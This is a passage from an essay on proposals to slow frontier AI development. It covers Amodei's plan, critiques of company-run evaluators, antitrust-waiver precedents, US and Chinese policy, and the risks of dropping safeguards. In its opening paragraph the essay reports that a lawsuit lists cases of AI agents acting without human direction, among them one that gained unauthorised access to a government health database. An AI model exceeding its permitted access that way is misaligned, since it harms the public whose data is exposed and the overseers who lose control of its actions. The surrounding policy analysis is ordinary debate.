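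Much of the evidence comes from the companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also lists cases of AI agents acting without human direction, including one agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

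Those cases are stronger evidence than the executives' predictions, some of which are more than ten years old. Companies have reasons to exaggerate how powerful their products will become, but whether a break-in happened is a matter of fact. The nonprofits still have to show that freezing all new models is the right remedy. An order would bind five American companies and leave Chinese ones free to continue, which is Amodei's concern about slowing down alone. But the nonprofits are not asking anyone to suspend a law, and the companies can answer them in court.

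### Who would control the slowdown

Dave Karpf, who studies technology companies' manifestos, thinks that Amodei is sincere but that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Earlier that year, the company's leaders had also dropped their implied promise to pause.

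Karpf is especially doubtful about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires them to. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will probably end up applying for a job with their employer. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check Enron before its collapse in 2001.

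Amodei partly answers this in his November essay, where he proposes that the law require evaluators and that government agencies or licensed organisations test models. Lifland supports both proposals and would also let the government block dangerous models, since he trusts it more than the companies to weigh the public interest. Karpf could fairly reply that a law modelled on what Anthropic already does would still cost its rivals more than it would cost Anthropic.

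The fear that an emergency will protect the biggest companies has a precedent. In 1933 Congress declared a national emergency over the Depression and exempted industries from antitrust law if they adopted codes on wages, prices and production. Large companies wrote many of the codes, and in 1934 a review board led by the lawyer Clarence Darrow found that the codes hurt small businesses. The Supreme Court struck the system down in 1935. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the AI companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

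The AI companies also helped cause the danger, which would count against a state that pleaded necessity. They could not expect much sympathy if they asked for a waiver to help them slow down. Amodei's answer would be that several other companies are also building AI, and that the danger would remain if one stopped alone. That is a good reason for a rule that covers every company, but a weaker one for letting the companies write it.

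### Washington and Beijing

Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants to slow AI down. Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, though he is open to some guardrails, and the White House accord the companies joined in September doesn't limit the pace of development. Democrats won back control of Congress in November and want regulation, so the US position could change. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down either. In July, Beijing launched its own international AI organisation with 29 founding members, which did not include the United States, Britain or the EU.

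Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. They recommend that Chinese companies decide in advance what precautions they will take when a model reaches a dangerous capability. Elaine Scarry's argument for thinking through emergencies in advance supports the same approach, which would not require either country to trust the other.

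Because political attitudes can change quickly after a disaster, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that extraordinary domestic and international efforts should not be ruled out. It doubts, however, that many forms of restraint would be feasible in practice. The aftermath of a disaster is also when governments are most likely to grab the powers that worried Kemp.

### Adding safeguards and removing them

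The emergency arguments for speeding up AI and for slowing it down both rely on an enormous possible loss, either domination by a rival or loss of control. The case for each measure therefore depends on how much of that loss it would prevent. Skipping a short test adds little to a lead, and a 14-day wait adds little time for safety research.

The arguments for slowing down and for dropping safeguards differ most in what happens if they are wrong. If a country slows down and the danger turns out to be small, it loses months of progress, and some patients die waiting for treatments that AI would have found sooner, but it can quickly speed up again. If it drops its safeguards and the danger turns out to be real, the harm may be irreversible. This favours slowing down as long as the country keeps its lead, because a permanent Chinese advantage would also be hard to undo.

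The slowdown argument also calls for removing fewer legal safeguards. Most of Amodei's plan would create ordinary rules, which legislators can debate on their merits without an emergency. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Many who fear losing to China want a federal ban on state AI laws instead.

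The speed limits would still restrict what companies may build. An antitrust waiver could outlast its purpose, and the companies that benefited from it would be the best placed to lobby for keeping it. A safer waiver would cover only named safety topics, require publication of what the companies agreed, and expire unless Congress voted to renew it. Mass surveillance would be the hardest measure to reverse, because the government could use it to watch the people trying to end it.
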